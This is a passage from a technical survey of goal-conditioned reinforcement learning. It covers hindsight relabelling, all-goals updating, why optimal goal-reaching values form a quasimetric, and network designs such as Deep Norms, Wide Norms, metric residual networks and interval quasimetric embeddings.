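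Schaul and colleagues also tried replacing the dot product with γ raised to the power ‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖, where the exponent is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. They did this to make bootstrapping more stable, since it keeps every value between 0 and 1. It also means that the base-γ logarithm of a value is the distance between the two embeddings.

Even so, this formula cannot describe the ring properly. If states and goals share one embedding, the estimates obey the triangle inequality, but they must be the same in both directions, although A to D is really three steps and D to A is one. If states and goals have separate embeddings, the two directions can differ, but each room has two points, one as a starting place and one as a goal. The gap between these points is the estimated distance from the room to itself, and the estimates for a route through that room can violate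 the triangle inequality by up to the size of the gap. Researchers later designed networks that obey the triangle inequality and still allow the two directions to differ.

### Relabelling goals after the fact

A network that accepts any goal still needs experience of reaching goals. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, each 0 or 1, and each action flips one of them. The agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row, and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. The shortest solution has one step for each bit that differs. But a row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible states, so an agent that doesn't know the solution will practically never reach its target by chance, and every reward it sees will be −1.

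Step penalties helped Koenig's tabular agents by pushing them towards actions they had not tried. The penalties help little here, since no agent can visit even a small fraction of a trillion states. Andrychowicz and colleagues make the same point about methods that encourage exploration.

Hindsight relabelling changes the goal after the episode. Suppose an agent in the ring starts at A with D as its goal, but the episode ends when it gets to C. It receives a reward of −1 for each of its two moves. The same moves would have been a success if the goal had been C. Hindsight relabelling therefore stores the trip a second time with C as the goal and recalculates the rewards, which are now −1 for the move to B and 0 for the move to C.

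The agent receives a goal and runs an episode, and the algorithm stores each transition with that goal. For each transition, the algorithm also picks one or more substitute goals from the states the agent reached, and stores a copy with each substitute goal and the reward the agent would have received for it. The network then trains on a random sample of the stored transitions. Because the agent was not trying to reach the substitute goals, the learning algorithm must be able to learn from data produced by a different policy, as Q-learning can. The method also needs a way to tell which goal a given state satisfies.

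Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. DQN alone solved the bit-flipping puzzle only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With relabelling, it easily solved puzzles of up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ states. The agent could have visited only a tiny fraction of these, so it succeeded almost entirely because the network generalised. The relabelled goals also get harder automatically, because an agent that has learned to reach nearby states reaches more distant ones in later episodes.

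The next experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. It did best when the substitute goals came from later in the same episode, with four or eight of them for each transition. Goals drawn at random from the whole of training worked much less well.

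One of their experiments shows why the distance to a goal has to be a travel time. They replaced the −1 penalty with rewards based on the straight-line distance between the object and its target. In the bit-flipping puzzle, such a reward would reveal the answer, because the squared straight-line distance between two rows of bits is the number of flips needed. But on the robot tasks, every version they tried failed, with or without relabelling. They suggest that such a reward penalizes the robot for moving the box the wrong way, and in some runs the robot learned not to touch the box.

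Andrychowicz and colleagues presented relabelling as a way to learn from rare rewards, and measured success by whether the object ended up in the right place. They did not present the values as travel times, but the −1 penalty does encode travel time, with two differences from DG-learning. First, the move that reaches the goal incurs no penalty, so the trip from A to C counts as one step. Second, the episode continues after arrival, so the value measures the discounted time spent away from the goal, which matches the travel time only if the agent stays there. Two years later, Eysenbach and colleagues treated values of this kind as distances in their graph search.

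### All-goals updating in large state spaces

Relabelling relies on the same fact as all-goals updating: the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions lead to. Andrychowicz and colleagues built mainly on the work of Schaul and colleagues and did not cite Kaelbling, but their method amounts to Kaelbling's suggestion of updating a chosen subset of goals, in this case goals the agent was known to have reached. The amount of computation depends on the number of substitute goals rather than the number of states, so the method is practical for enormous state spaces.

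The choice of subset affects which distances the agent learns. In the earlier example, one recorded trip goes from A through B to C and the other from C through D to A. If substitute goals come only from later in the same trip, the agent never trains on reaching D from A, since no trip goes from A to D. Whether it finds that route then depends on how well the network generalises. With all-goals updating, the agent does train on this pair, and by replaying the same moves it learns that D is one step from C, then two from B, and then three from A. When actions have random outcomes, choosing only goals that the agent reached can also bias the estimates.

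Drawing goals at random covers pairs like A and D. But as Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018) point out in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, the agent may have no way to reach many of these goals from where it is, and a network can easily bootstrap from wrong values for them. A table avoids part of this problem because an error in one entry doesn't spread to unrelated ones.

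Random goals can still work well. Veeriah and colleagues trained a network on images of a small world with two rooms, a door, a switch and a movable block. Any of the 5,728 possible images could be a goal. Every training update combined 32 stored transitions with 16 goals drawn at random from the images seen so far. After about 3 million steps, the agent had learned to reach every goal. An agent that used the same network but learned only about the goal it was pursuing made little progress. In a second experiment, the agent could reach about 60 percent of the goals that Veeriah and colleagues had kept out of training. A table cannot do this, because it has no entry for a goal until the agent has trained on it.

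Pardo and colleagues found a way to update every goal again, provided that the goals are positions on a screen. Their network takes only the current image as input and outputs a value for every position and action in one calculation, whereas earlier designs needed one calculation per goal. As in DG-learning, each transition updates the values of all positions for the action the agent took. The reward is 1 on arrival, so a goal k steps away has the value γ^(k−1). They interpret these values as numbers of steps and call the output a distance map.

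They trained it on about a million transitions from 2,317 random mazes, each 16 by 16 squares, and tested it on ten new ones. The best version picked the correct first move for 99 percent of the pairs of starting points and reachable goals. This score measures only the first move, so it doesn't show that the step counts were accurate.

For comparison, Pardo and colleagues trained a network that takes the goal as an input, in the style of a UVFA, on the same mazes. Its values faded evenly with distance from the agent's position, regardless of walls, so it had learned something close to straight-line distance. They saw all their networks go through this phase early in training, and thought this one might have needed many more updates to get past it.

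## Which properties of a distance goal-reaching values have

The straight-line distance that Pardo and colleagues' network came close to learning is a metric, the ordinary mathematical notion of distance. A metric d gives every pair of points a number and obeys four rules:

- No distance is negative.
- The distance from a point to itself is zero, and the distance between two different points is not.
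- The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x (symmetry).
- The distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z (the triangle inequality).

A quasimetric has all of these properties except symmetry. *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics* (Wang and Isola, 2022) gives examples such as travel times on one-way roads or against gravity, and a grid world with one-way doors.

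The natural candidate for such a distance is the negated optimal value under the undiscounted step penalty, d*(s,g) = −V*(s,g). This is the lowest average number of steps any policy takes to get the agent from s to g. In the ring, it is the table of shortest arrival times.

### Signs, zeros and the way back

No step adds a negative amount to d*, so d* cannot be negative. In the ring, d* is not symmetric, because going from A to D takes longer than going from D to A. The length of the round trip is symmetric, but it is four steps for every pair of different rooms, so using it would make all the rooms equally far apart.

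The rule about zero distances has a weak and a strict version. Wang and colleagues require only that d(x,x) = 0. Wang and Isola, and Myers and colleagues (2024), also require that different points are never at distance zero. If every step has a cost of 1, d* satisfies the strict version, because an agent already at its goal needs no steps and any other agent needs at least one. But Wang and colleagues allow zero-cost transitions. If the door from A to B had zero cost, B would be at distance zero from A, and d* would be a quasimetric only under the weak version.

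Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, need the weak version for a different reason. They measure distances among both states and state-action pairs. The distance from a state to the same state paired with any action is zero, because choosing an action takes no time. The raw score of a contrastive critic, a network that learns to predict which states come later, fails even the weak version, because it can give a state a nonzero distance to itself.

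Definitions also differ on whether distances can be infinite. Wang and Isola allow infinite distances, while Wang and colleagues and the 2024 paper by Myers and colleagues require finite ones. If someone locks the door from D to A, d*(D,A) is infinite, and only Wang and Isola's definition still applies to the ring.

### The triangle inequality, premise by premise

As long as the doors work, the triangle inequality is easy to prove. The routes from A to D through C are only some of the routes from A to D, so requiring a stop in C cannot shorten the trip. Wang and colleagues make this argument for optimal values in general. But when transitions are random, the agent chooses a policy rather than a route, so a careful proof has to compare policies.

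Let the agent start in s with g as its goal, and let w be any other state. The agent first follows the best policy for reaching w. As soon as it gets there, it switches to the best policy for reaching g. If the first part takes T₁ steps and the second takes T₂, the agent reaches g after at most T₁ + T₂ steps. It arrives earlier if it happens to pass through g on the way to w. On average, then, it needs at most d*(s,w) + d*(w,g) steps. The best policy for g is at least as fast as this two-part policy, so

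d*(s,g) ≤ d*(s,w) + d*(w,g).

This works only if the agent can see what state it is in, because otherwise it doesn't know when to switch. For example, an agent might have two actions, left and right. In room A, left leads to B half the time and otherwise does nothing, and right does nothing. In B, left leads back to A and right leads to C. The agent knows where it starts but cannot see where it is after that. Getting from A to B takes two steps on average, and getting from B to C takes one, so an agent that could see its state would get from A to C in three steps on average. The blind agent cannot tell whether left has worked, so the best it can do is alternate left and right, which takes four steps on average and violates the triangle inequality.

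The agent must also be free to change its behaviour at w. This takes memory, since after leaving w it has to remember that it has been there. The policies considered so far are memoryless, meaning they depend only on the current state and the goal. However, in a Markov decision process memory gives no advantage for reaching a single goal. Some memoryless policy does at least as well as the two-part policy, so allowing memory would not lower d*.

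The last premise is the Markov property. Once the agent is in w, the rest of the trip must not depend on how it got there, so w has to be a complete state. If w were a set of states, such as a location that a car can pass through at any speed, the car might enter it too fast to make the next turn.

None of these premises requires reliable doors. If the agent may never reach w, d*(s,w) is infinite and the inequality is true but uninformative.

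The same two-part policy gives a rule for arrival values. Because the agent needs at most T₁ + T₂ steps, its reward is worth at least γ^T₁ × γ^T₂. By the Markov property, T₂ does not depend on T₁, so the average of this product is the product of the averages:

V*(s,g) ≥ V*(s,w) × V*(w,g).

Taking base-γ logarithms turns the product into a sum and, because γ is less than 1, reverses the inequality, which again gives the triangle inequality. The argument also covers trips that never arrive, which contribute 0 to the average.

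Chowdhury and colleagues also point out that this rule holds with random transitions. Other papers state their results more narrowly than they need to. For example, *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) gives the quasimetric result only for deterministic transitions, equal step costs and no discounting.

The table below shows the ring with γ = 0.9 when the door from C to D sticks half the time.

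| Distance | A to C | C to D | Sum | A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average arrival time | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Base-γ logarithm of arrival value | 2 | 1.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Negated discounted penalty | 1.90 | 1.82 | 3.72 | 3.37 |

The discounted penalty also satisfies the inequality. If a and b are the arrival values of the two parts, the whole trip has an arrival value of at least ab, and 1 − ab is never more than (1 − a) + (1 − b). Dividing by 1 − γ gives the penalties. But the sum in the last row is larger than the direct distance, even though every trip from A to D goes through C. The discounted penalty therefore adds distance for a stop that the agent always passes, while the other two measures do not.

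The product rule also depends on the agent collecting its reward only once, as in Park and colleagues' main setting. If the doors work and the agent can keep collecting reward at its goal, the value is 8.1 from A to C, 9 from C to D and 7.29 from A to D. The rule then fails, because the product of the first two values is 72.9, ten times the value from A to D.

Random branches make the inequality loose. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, a teleporter sends the agent to platform X or platform Y with equal probability. The goal is one step from X and ten steps from Y. With γ = 0.99, the teleporter's arrival value for the goal is 0.938. Its arrival value for X is only 0.495, because half the trips never go there. Multiplying this by 0.99 for the last step gives a lower bound of 0.490, well below the true value of 0.938.

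A method that treats a recorded jump to X as one certain step gets 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 instead. This value implies that the goal is two steps away, while the arrival value implies 6.4 steps. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the error to the value assigned to the single jump rather than to the multiplication.

### Which arrival times break down

The proof seems to contradict Myers and colleagues' 2024 claim that arrival times, which they call hitting times, fail as distances when transitions are random. They cite evidence from work that Akella (2023) describes in detail in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

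Akella criticizes measuring arrival times by training a network to predict the number of steps between two states from the same recorded trajectory. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) uses a distance of this kind, the expected number of steps from one state to another given that the policy visited both in the same episode. This average leaves out episodes that never reached the second state.

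Akella's counterexample has six states and gives the agent no choices. From state 1, the agent moves to state 2 with probability p and otherwise to state 3. From 2, it reaches state 6 with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap. From 3, it always reaches 6 by way of state 4. When p is one half, every trip that gets from 1 to 2 takes one step, as does every trip that gets from 2 to 6, so by the triangle inequality the distance from 1 to 6 should be at most 2. But a quarter of all trips from 1 reach 6 in two steps and half reach it in three, so the trips that arrive take 2.67 steps on average.

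The inequality fails even without the trap, which Akella gives as the cause. If state 2 always led to state 6, the agent would always arrive, in 2.5 steps on average, but the distance by way of state 2 would still be 2. The distance of 1 from state 1 to state 2 is misleading because it leaves out the half of trips that go to state 3.

The triangle inequality does hold for distances averaged over all trips, because the agent may never get from state 1 to state 2, which makes that distance infinite. It also holds for arrival values. The trips from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 6 are each worth γ/2, so their product is γ²/4, which is less than the trip from 1 to 6 is worth, γ²/4 + γ³/2. Akella accepts that optimal values form a quasimetric, and uses this to show that averages over successful trips cannot be the optimal values for any reward function.

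Akella also objects that the average arrival time is infinite if there is any chance of never arriving, and this objection does apply to the full average. The triangle inequality still holds, but the distance is infinite both for a policy that fails on one trip in a hundred and for one that fails on 99.

Myers and colleagues propose a distance that is finite wherever the agent has some chance of arriving. A lemma in their appendix shows that it equals the negative logarithm of the best arrival value. It therefore still depends on arrival times, but it averages γ^T instead of T. Their proof of the triangle inequality also has the agent change policies at w. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2014) had already proposed a quasimetric for random environments that reflects the minimum cumulative cost between two states.

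Myers and colleagues list two other candidates. The first, the best probability of ever reaching g, obeys the same product rule as the arrival value, so its negative logarithm satisfies the triangle inequality. In the ring with working doors, however, that logarithm is zero for every pair of rooms. The second, the probability of being at the goal at one particular time, does not obey the product rule. In exactly one step, an agent can certainly get from A to B or from B to C, but it cannot get from A to C.

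In the same paper, Myers and colleagues say it is unclear whether the distance learned by Wang and colleagues' method obeys the inequality when transitions are random. The optimal value that the method is meant to learn does obey it, but the method may not find that value in a random environment.

### Every quasimetric is the value of some task

Wang and colleagues also prove the converse: every quasimetric is the negated optimal value of some goal-reaching problem.

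The proof of the converse builds a decision process from any quasimetric d. The points become states, and from each state the agent can jump directly to any state in a single action, at a cost equal to the distance to it. With the ring's table, the agent can jump from A to D at a cost of 3 and from D to A at a cost of 1. It could also jump from A to C for 2 and then from C to D for 1, but the triangle inequality guarantees that no series of jumps has a lower total cost than the direct one. The lowest cost of getting from s to g is therefore d(s,g). If the table violated the inequality by listing 5 for A to D, the agent would go through C, and the optimal cost would be 3.

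The quasimetric rules are therefore the right restriction to build into a value network, because they exclude no possible table of optimal values and no stricter rule holds for every environment. The restriction exists only because there are many goals. Wang and colleagues note that the optimal values for a single fixed goal can be any function of the state. In the ring's table, a single column could hold almost any numbers, and the triangle inequality restricts only how the columns relate to one another.

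The construction assigns a different cost to each jump. If transitions are deterministic and every step has a cost of 1, all distances are whole numbers, and the shortest path between two states five units apart passes through four other states. So a quasimetric with only two points, five units apart, cannot come from such an environment.

Random transitions remove most of this limit. Suppose an attempt to jump from s to g succeeds with probability 1/d(s,g) and otherwise leaves the agent at s. The agent then needs d(s,g) attempts on average, and the triangle inequality again means that aiming for another state first does not help. Equal step costs with such jumps can therefore reproduce any quasimetric on a finite set of states, provided the distances between different states are finite and at least 1.

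The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach every goal from every state, since Wang and colleagues define distances as finite. The proof has two further gaps, both easy to close. In the constructed process, an agent can jump from A to itself at no cost. If it did so forever, its total cost would be 0, which is lower than the cost of reaching D. The optimal value therefore matches the distance only if one compares only policies that reach the goal.

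The proof also includes the claim that the result holds for any discount factor, but this is wrong if the agent discounts its costs. With γ = 0.9, the direct jump from A to D still costs 3, while three jumps through B and C cost 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the optimal cost is no longer the distance in the original table.

### Policies that aim at a goal and policies that ignore it

The proof of the triangle inequality relies on the best policy for g doing at least as well as the two-part policy. Any other policy may do worse, and then the inequality can fail. Suppose an agent moves through the ring without delay, except that when its goal is C, it waits in A with probability 0.9 at each step. It takes 10 steps on average to leave A and one more to get from B to C, so its average distance from A to C is 11, even though its distances from A to B and from B to C are one each. The agent could reach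 C in two steps by acting as if its goal were B and switching to C once it got there, but that would be a different policy.

Arrival values show the same violation. With γ = 0.9, this agent's trip from A to C has a value of 0.43, while the values of the two shorter trips multiply to 0.81.

Wang and colleagues use a more extreme example with three states in a cycle. The agent moves from the first state to the second when the second is its goal, and from the second to the third when the third is its goal. But if it starts in the first state with the third as its goal, it stays put forever. The two short trips take one step each, and the long one never ends. (The published proof assigns the infinite distance to the trip from the third state to the first, apparently by mistake.)

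If the agent has the same habit of waiting whatever its goal is, the violation disappears:

| Policy | A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Waits in A only when the goal is C | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Waits in A whatever the goal | 10 | 1 | 11 |

A policy that ignores the goal cannot break the triangle inequality. The agent behaves the same way before and after it reaches w, so if it continues, it gets to g after at most T₁ + T₂ steps. Wang and Isola list the expected hitting times of Markov chains, which are random processes without choices, among their examples of quasimetrics. Myers and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their own distance in 2024.

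Such distances can satisfy the triangle inequality without being the shortest possible. The coin-tossing agent's average travel times satisfy it, but each is twice the shortest distance.

Akella's six-state example also has no goal-directed behaviour, and its distances still break the rule because they are averages over successful trips only.

This helps to explain a claim in the 2025 paper by Myers and colleagues that any temporal distance obeys the triangle inequality, including those that Monte Carlo methods learn. The claim seems to contradict the examples from Wang and colleagues and from Akella, but it is correct under that paper's definitions. There, the policy chooses actions from the current state alone, and the Monte Carlo distances come from the probabilities of reaching states, as arrival values do, rather than from the average length of successful trips. Wang and colleagues also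 give the policy a goal as an input, so it can move quickly towards one room and slowly towards another.

The same difference in definitions explains why Myers and colleagues seem to disagree with Wang and colleagues about whether a single policy can be optimal for all goals. Myers and colleagues state that no single policy generally is, while Wang and colleagues state that one is. In the ring, no policy that ignores the goal can stop in C when C is the goal and in D when D is, but a goal-conditioned policy can.

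Recorded data are harder to classify because they often come from agents whose goals nobody wrote down. Myers and colleagues noted in 2024 that an agent's earlier states and actions can then reveal its goal. Such data differ from the output of a single policy that ignores the goal.

The earlier dataset contains two trips, one from A to C and one from C through D to A. If a single goal-blind policy had produced both, it would sometimes continue to D after reaching C from A, and a larger dataset would include such a trip. But if the first agent stopped because C was its goal, no number of similar trips will lead from A to D. Measured by these records alone, C is two steps from A and D is one step from C, but D is infinitely far from A. A learned distance that obeys the triangle inequality and gets the two short distances right must put D at most three steps from A.

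## Neural networks built to output distances

An ordinary neural network that takes two states as inputs can output any number for any pair. Optimal travel times always form a quasimetric, so Wang and colleagues argue for searching only among quasimetrics, a much smaller set of functions.

Restricting a network to quasimetrics also helps it predict distances for pairs of states it was not trained on. Wang and Isola trained networks on eight of the nine distances between ordered pairs of three states, a, b and c, leaving out the distance from a to c. The triangle inequality puts this distance between 28 and 31. It can be at most the length of the route through b, and it must be long enough that going from a to b through c is no shorter than the known distance from a to b. An ordinary network fitted the eight known distances well, but over 100 runs many of its predictions for the ninth fell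 far outside the range. A network restricted to quasimetrics fitted the known distances equally well and consistently predicted a value within the range.

Restricted networks usually have an encoder, which turns each state into an embedding, and a head, a simple formula that turns two embeddings into a distance. If the head satisfies the triangle inequality for all embeddings, the whole network satisfies it for all states, whatever the encoder has learned.

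### What Euclidean distance leaves out

The most familiar head is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. It is symmetric, so it must assign the same value to A to D (3 steps) and D to A (1 step), and the value that minimizes squared error is 2. The best value for every other pair of rooms is also 2. Four points can all be 2 apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so this is the best Euclidean fit to the ring. Because all the rooms are then equally far apart, the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

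Euclidean distance can also fail when travel times are symmetric. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that matches the ring with doors that open both ways, where neighbouring rooms are 1 apart and opposite rooms are 2 apart. B is one step from both A and C, which are two steps from each other, so B's embedding has to lie exactly halfway between theirs. So does D's, which puts B and D at the same point in any number of dimensions, although they should be 2 apart. The best Euclidean fit is a square with neighbours 1.21 apart and opposite rooms 1.71 apart.

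### Any finite quasimetric as a largest difference

A different formula can represent every quasimetric on a finite set of states exactly, provided that all distances are finite. Describe each state by the list of its distances to all states. To get the distance from s to g, subtract g's list from s's list and take the largest positive difference, or 0 if there is none:

d(s,g) = max over z of (d(s,z) − d(g,z))₊

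The subscript + means that negative numbers count as 0. In the ring, A's list is (0, 1, 2, 3) and D's is (1, 2, 3, 0). Subtracting D's list from A's gives (−1, −1, −1, 3), so the distance from A to D is 3. Subtracting the other way gives (1, 1, 1, −3), so the distance from D to A is 1.

This works because of the triangle inequality. Since d(s,z) is at most d(s,g) + d(g,z), the difference d(s,z) − d(g,z) is at most d(s,g). When z is g, the difference equals d(s,g), because g is at distance 0 from itself.

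The formula also gives a quasimetric if the lists contain arbitrary numbers, though the distance between different states may then be zero. A network can therefore learn any lists without breaking the triangle inequality.

Exact distances can require long lists. The ring needs all four numbers, one for each of its three-step trips. In a large environment, a list might cover only a few landmarks, and the largest difference may then be less than the true distance, but never more. Adding up distances along a chain of landmarks, as Kaelbling's HDG does, errs in the opposite direction.

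### Deep Norms and Wide Norms

Pitis and colleagues designed two heads that depend only on the difference between the embeddings, x = φ(g) − φ(s). The differences from s to w and from w to g add up to the difference from s to g, so the triangle inequality requires the function f that maps x to a distance to satisfy f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y). This holds if f is convex, meaning that its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points, and if multiplying x by a positive number multiplies f(x) by the same number. Then f(x + y) is twice the value of f at the midpoint of x and y, which is at most f(x) + f(y).

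A Deep Norm is a network with several layers that has both properties. Layer i computes

hᵢ = gᵢ(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢx)

and the output of the last layer is the distance. The weights Wᵢ, which act on the previous layer, cannot be negative, while the weights Uᵢ, which act on x, can be any numbers. The functions gᵢ, such as taking the larger of two inputs, preserve both properties. The original version could output a negative distance, because the larger of −2 and −1 is still negative. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, corrected this by setting negative values in the last layer to 0.

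A Wide Norm combines many simple lengths side by side:

‖x‖ = α × max ‖Wᵢx‖₂ + (1 − α) × mean ‖Wᵢx‖₂

The formula multiplies x by each matrix Wᵢ and takes the Euclidean length of each result, and α sets the balance between the largest length and the average. Since x and −x give the same lengths, this version is symmetric. To make it asymmetric, Pitis and colleagues replace x with a list of its positive and negative parts and restrict the weights. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 0 for A and 1 for D. If positive differences have a weight of 3 and negative ones a weight of 1, the distance from A to D is 3 and the distance from D to A is 1.

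Pitis and colleagues proved that both designs can approximate any nonnegative function with the two properties. In an earlier paper, Wang and Isola concluded from this that the designs could represent only some quasimetrics, but they later proved that the designs can approximate any quasimetric with finite distances. The largest positive difference between two lists is a nonnegative function with the two properties, so the designs can approximate it, and the encoder only has to output suitable lists.

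Deep Norms and Wide Norms can perform quite differently in practice. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues took 200-by-200 tables of asymmetric numbers that broke the triangle inequality and looked for nearby tables that obeyed it. On their relative measure of change, Deep Norms changed the tables by 7 percent, Wide Norms by 19 percent, and Euclidean distance by 20 percent.

### Metric residual networks

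The metric residual network, or MRN, adds a symmetric part to the largest positive difference. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

d(x,y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂ + max over i of (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y))₊

where φ and h are learned. They prove that, with enough components hᵢ, this formula can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact set of states as closely as desired. (Compact roughly means that the set is bounded and includes its edges.) The second term alone would be enough for this. Liu and colleagues include the first because they expect symmetry to speed up learning, while the second term makes the result accurate.

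The test environment was a square where the agent could move freely in one region but could not move down in the other. The networks learned from only 20 pairs of points. The symmetric part of the network could not fit the distances well on its own. The full network became more accurate as the free region grew and the distances became more symmetric.

The original formula squared the first term, which can break the triangle inequality. If three embeddings are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from the first to the last is 4, but the squared distances between neighbors add up to only 2. Wang and Isola removed the square, and recent work such as *NFTR* (2026) uses the corrected form.

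Even with this correction, Liu and colleagues' critic can still violate the triangle inequality. The network that embeds the goal also receives the current state, so the same goal can have a different embedding for each state. In principle, the critic could embed every current state at one point and place each goal at any distance from it. Wang and colleagues consider this a significant relaxation of the quasimetric restriction.

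### Interval quasimetric embeddings

An interval quasimetric embedding, or IQE, measures how much of the number line the agent covers. Suppose that the embeddings of s and g are lists of numbers, u and v. Wherever the number in v is larger than the matching number in u, draw the interval from uⱼ to vⱼ. The distance is the total length that these intervals cover, counting overlaps once:

d(u,v) = length of the union over j of [uⱼ, max(uⱼ, vⱼ)]

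One list of six numbers per room is enough to represent the ring exactly:

| Room | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 |
| D | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

From A to D, only the third number increases, from 0 to 3, so the distance is 3. From D to A, the last three numbers all increase over the same interval, from 3 to 4, so the distance is 1. From D to B, the intervals cover 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, so the distance is 2. The other nine distances are also correct.

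The head must count overlaps only once here. If it added up all the increases, the distance there minus the distance back would equal the sum of the goal's numbers minus the sum of the starting room's. Each door in the ring takes one step to go through and three steps to undo, so the sum would have to fall by 2 at every door. It would then be lower when the agent returned to A, but the same room must have the same sum.

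The triangle inequality holds because the two trips to and from a stop together cover every part of the line that the direct trip covers. If a point lies between uⱼ and vⱼ, the first trip covers it when wⱼ is at or above it, and the second trip covers it when wⱼ is below it, where w is the stop's embedding.

In practice, an embedding has several such lists. The simplest version adds up their distances. Another, called maxmean, combines their maximum and mean as in a Wide Norm. With one number per list and no weight on the mean, maxmean can represent any finite quasimetric exactly. This uses the lists of distances from the earlier construction with a minus sign, because the intervals measure increases. For continuous quasimetrics, maxmean has the same approximation guarantee as the MRN. For the sum, Wang and Isola prove a weaker bound, in which the error can grow with the number of states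 and the complexity of the graph.

These theorems show that a suitable encoder exists, but not that training will find it. Ease of training was the main reason for replacing the Poisson quasimetric embedding from Wang and Isola's earlier paper. In that design, each component can contribute only a limited amount to the distance. As a component approaches its limit, changes to the embedding hardly affect the output, and learning slows. An IQE has no such limit, since doubling all the numbers in the embeddings doubles the distance. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025), which compares a simple quasimetric with Wide Norms and IQEs, notes that the choice of quasimetric affects how much computation is needed and how training proceeds.

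All these heads output finite numbers, so they can represent an unreachable goal only as a very distant one. Wang and Isola suggest capping distances at some maximum, which preserves the triangle inequality.

### Why an ordinary network can fail

A sufficiently large ordinary network can also represent any quasimetric, but it may not learn the triangle inequality from examples. Wang and Isola prove that a large class of learning methods can fail to do so, including nearest-neighbour prediction, a standard form of linear regression, and very wide neural networks in a theoretical limit known as the neural tangent kernel regime.

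These methods receive the two states joined into one long input and do not connect a state in the first position with the same state in the second. The proof takes advantage of this with two training sets. In both, the distance from x to z is some large number c, say 100, and the distance from w to z is 1. They differ in two other pairs:

| | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
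| Distance of 1 | x to y | x to y′ |
| Distance of 1 | y to w′ | y to w |
| Limit on y to z | at least 99 | at most 2 |

In the first set, y must be far from z, because otherwise x would have a short route to z through y. In the second set, y has a short route to z through w. Swapping the labels y and y′, and w and w′, wherever they appear as destinations turns the first set into the second. If each state's input only identifies the state, methods of this class make the same predictions after such a swap, provided the test pair is swapped too. The swap leaves the test pair unchanged, because y is its starting point and z is its destination. The method must therefore predict the same distance in both cases, and it is badly wrong in at least one. A shared encoder avoids this problem because it gives each state the same embedding as a starting point and as a destination.

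Wang and Isola extend the argument to graphs that contain many copies of this pattern. For training sets that are neither very small nor nearly complete, there is a probability of about one half or more that such a method outputs negative distances, fits the training data arbitrarily badly, or violates the triangle inequality by an arbitrarily large factor. The result concerns specially constructed graphs, and Wang and Isola suggest that an average-case analysis might show when ordinary networks do learn good approximations.

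Results on a real graph are less one-sided. Wang and Isola trained networks to predict how many links a reader must follow from one web page to another, on a graph of 685,230 pages. They trained on 2.5 million pairs and evaluated on 150,000 others. The first column of numbers below is the squared error in γ^d with γ = 0.9, multiplied by 1,000. The second is the average error, in links, for pairs where a route exists.

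| Network | Squared error × 1,000 | Error in links |
|---|---|---|
| IQE, sum | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| IQE, maxmean | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary network with a penalty for violations | 2.81 | 2.21 |
| Ordinary network | 3.09 | 2.12 |
| Wide Norm | 3.53 | 1.77 |
| Deep Norm, corrected | 4.76 | 2.04 |
| MRN, corrected | 6.88 | 2.51 |
| Best symmetric embedding | 17.60 | 7.54 |

The IQEs were clearly the most accurate, but the ordinary network had a lower squared error than the Wide Norm, the Deep Norm and the MRN. Guaranteeing the triangle inequality was therefore not enough to outperform an ordinary network. The MRN's squared error was 10.82 before the correction. Penalizing an ordinary network for violating the inequality made little difference. Dot products did worst, with a squared error of 48.

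### What the restriction costs during training

The optimal values form a quasimetric, but during training a network also has to represent many intermediate estimates. Wang and colleagues point out that temporal-difference learning depends on representing these estimates accurately, and that the estimates may violate the triangle inequality.

Not all of them do. In the ring, DG-learning's estimates obey the inequality after every move. But the travel times of the agent from the previous section, which dawdles in A only when its goal is C, violate it. They are 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 11 from A to C. The closest a quasimetric network can get to just these three numbers, by squared error, is 4, 4 and 8, which overstates the two short trips and understates the long one. An algorithm that evaluates this policy in order to improve it would be working from wrong values for all three trips.

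Wang and colleagues conclude that using a quasimetric network in a standard algorithm may bring only minor benefits, and they developed a training method specifically for such networks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that multistep quasimetric estimation, which combines recorded stretches of several steps with a learned distance, can be sensitive to a badly chosen quasimetric restriction.

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) tested the restriction by changing the critic's network while keeping the same temporal-difference method. In a maze for a four-legged robot, an ordinary network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. Pardo and colleagues had seen the same error in their mazes. With an IQE, the critic largely avoided this error, and success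 rates rose.

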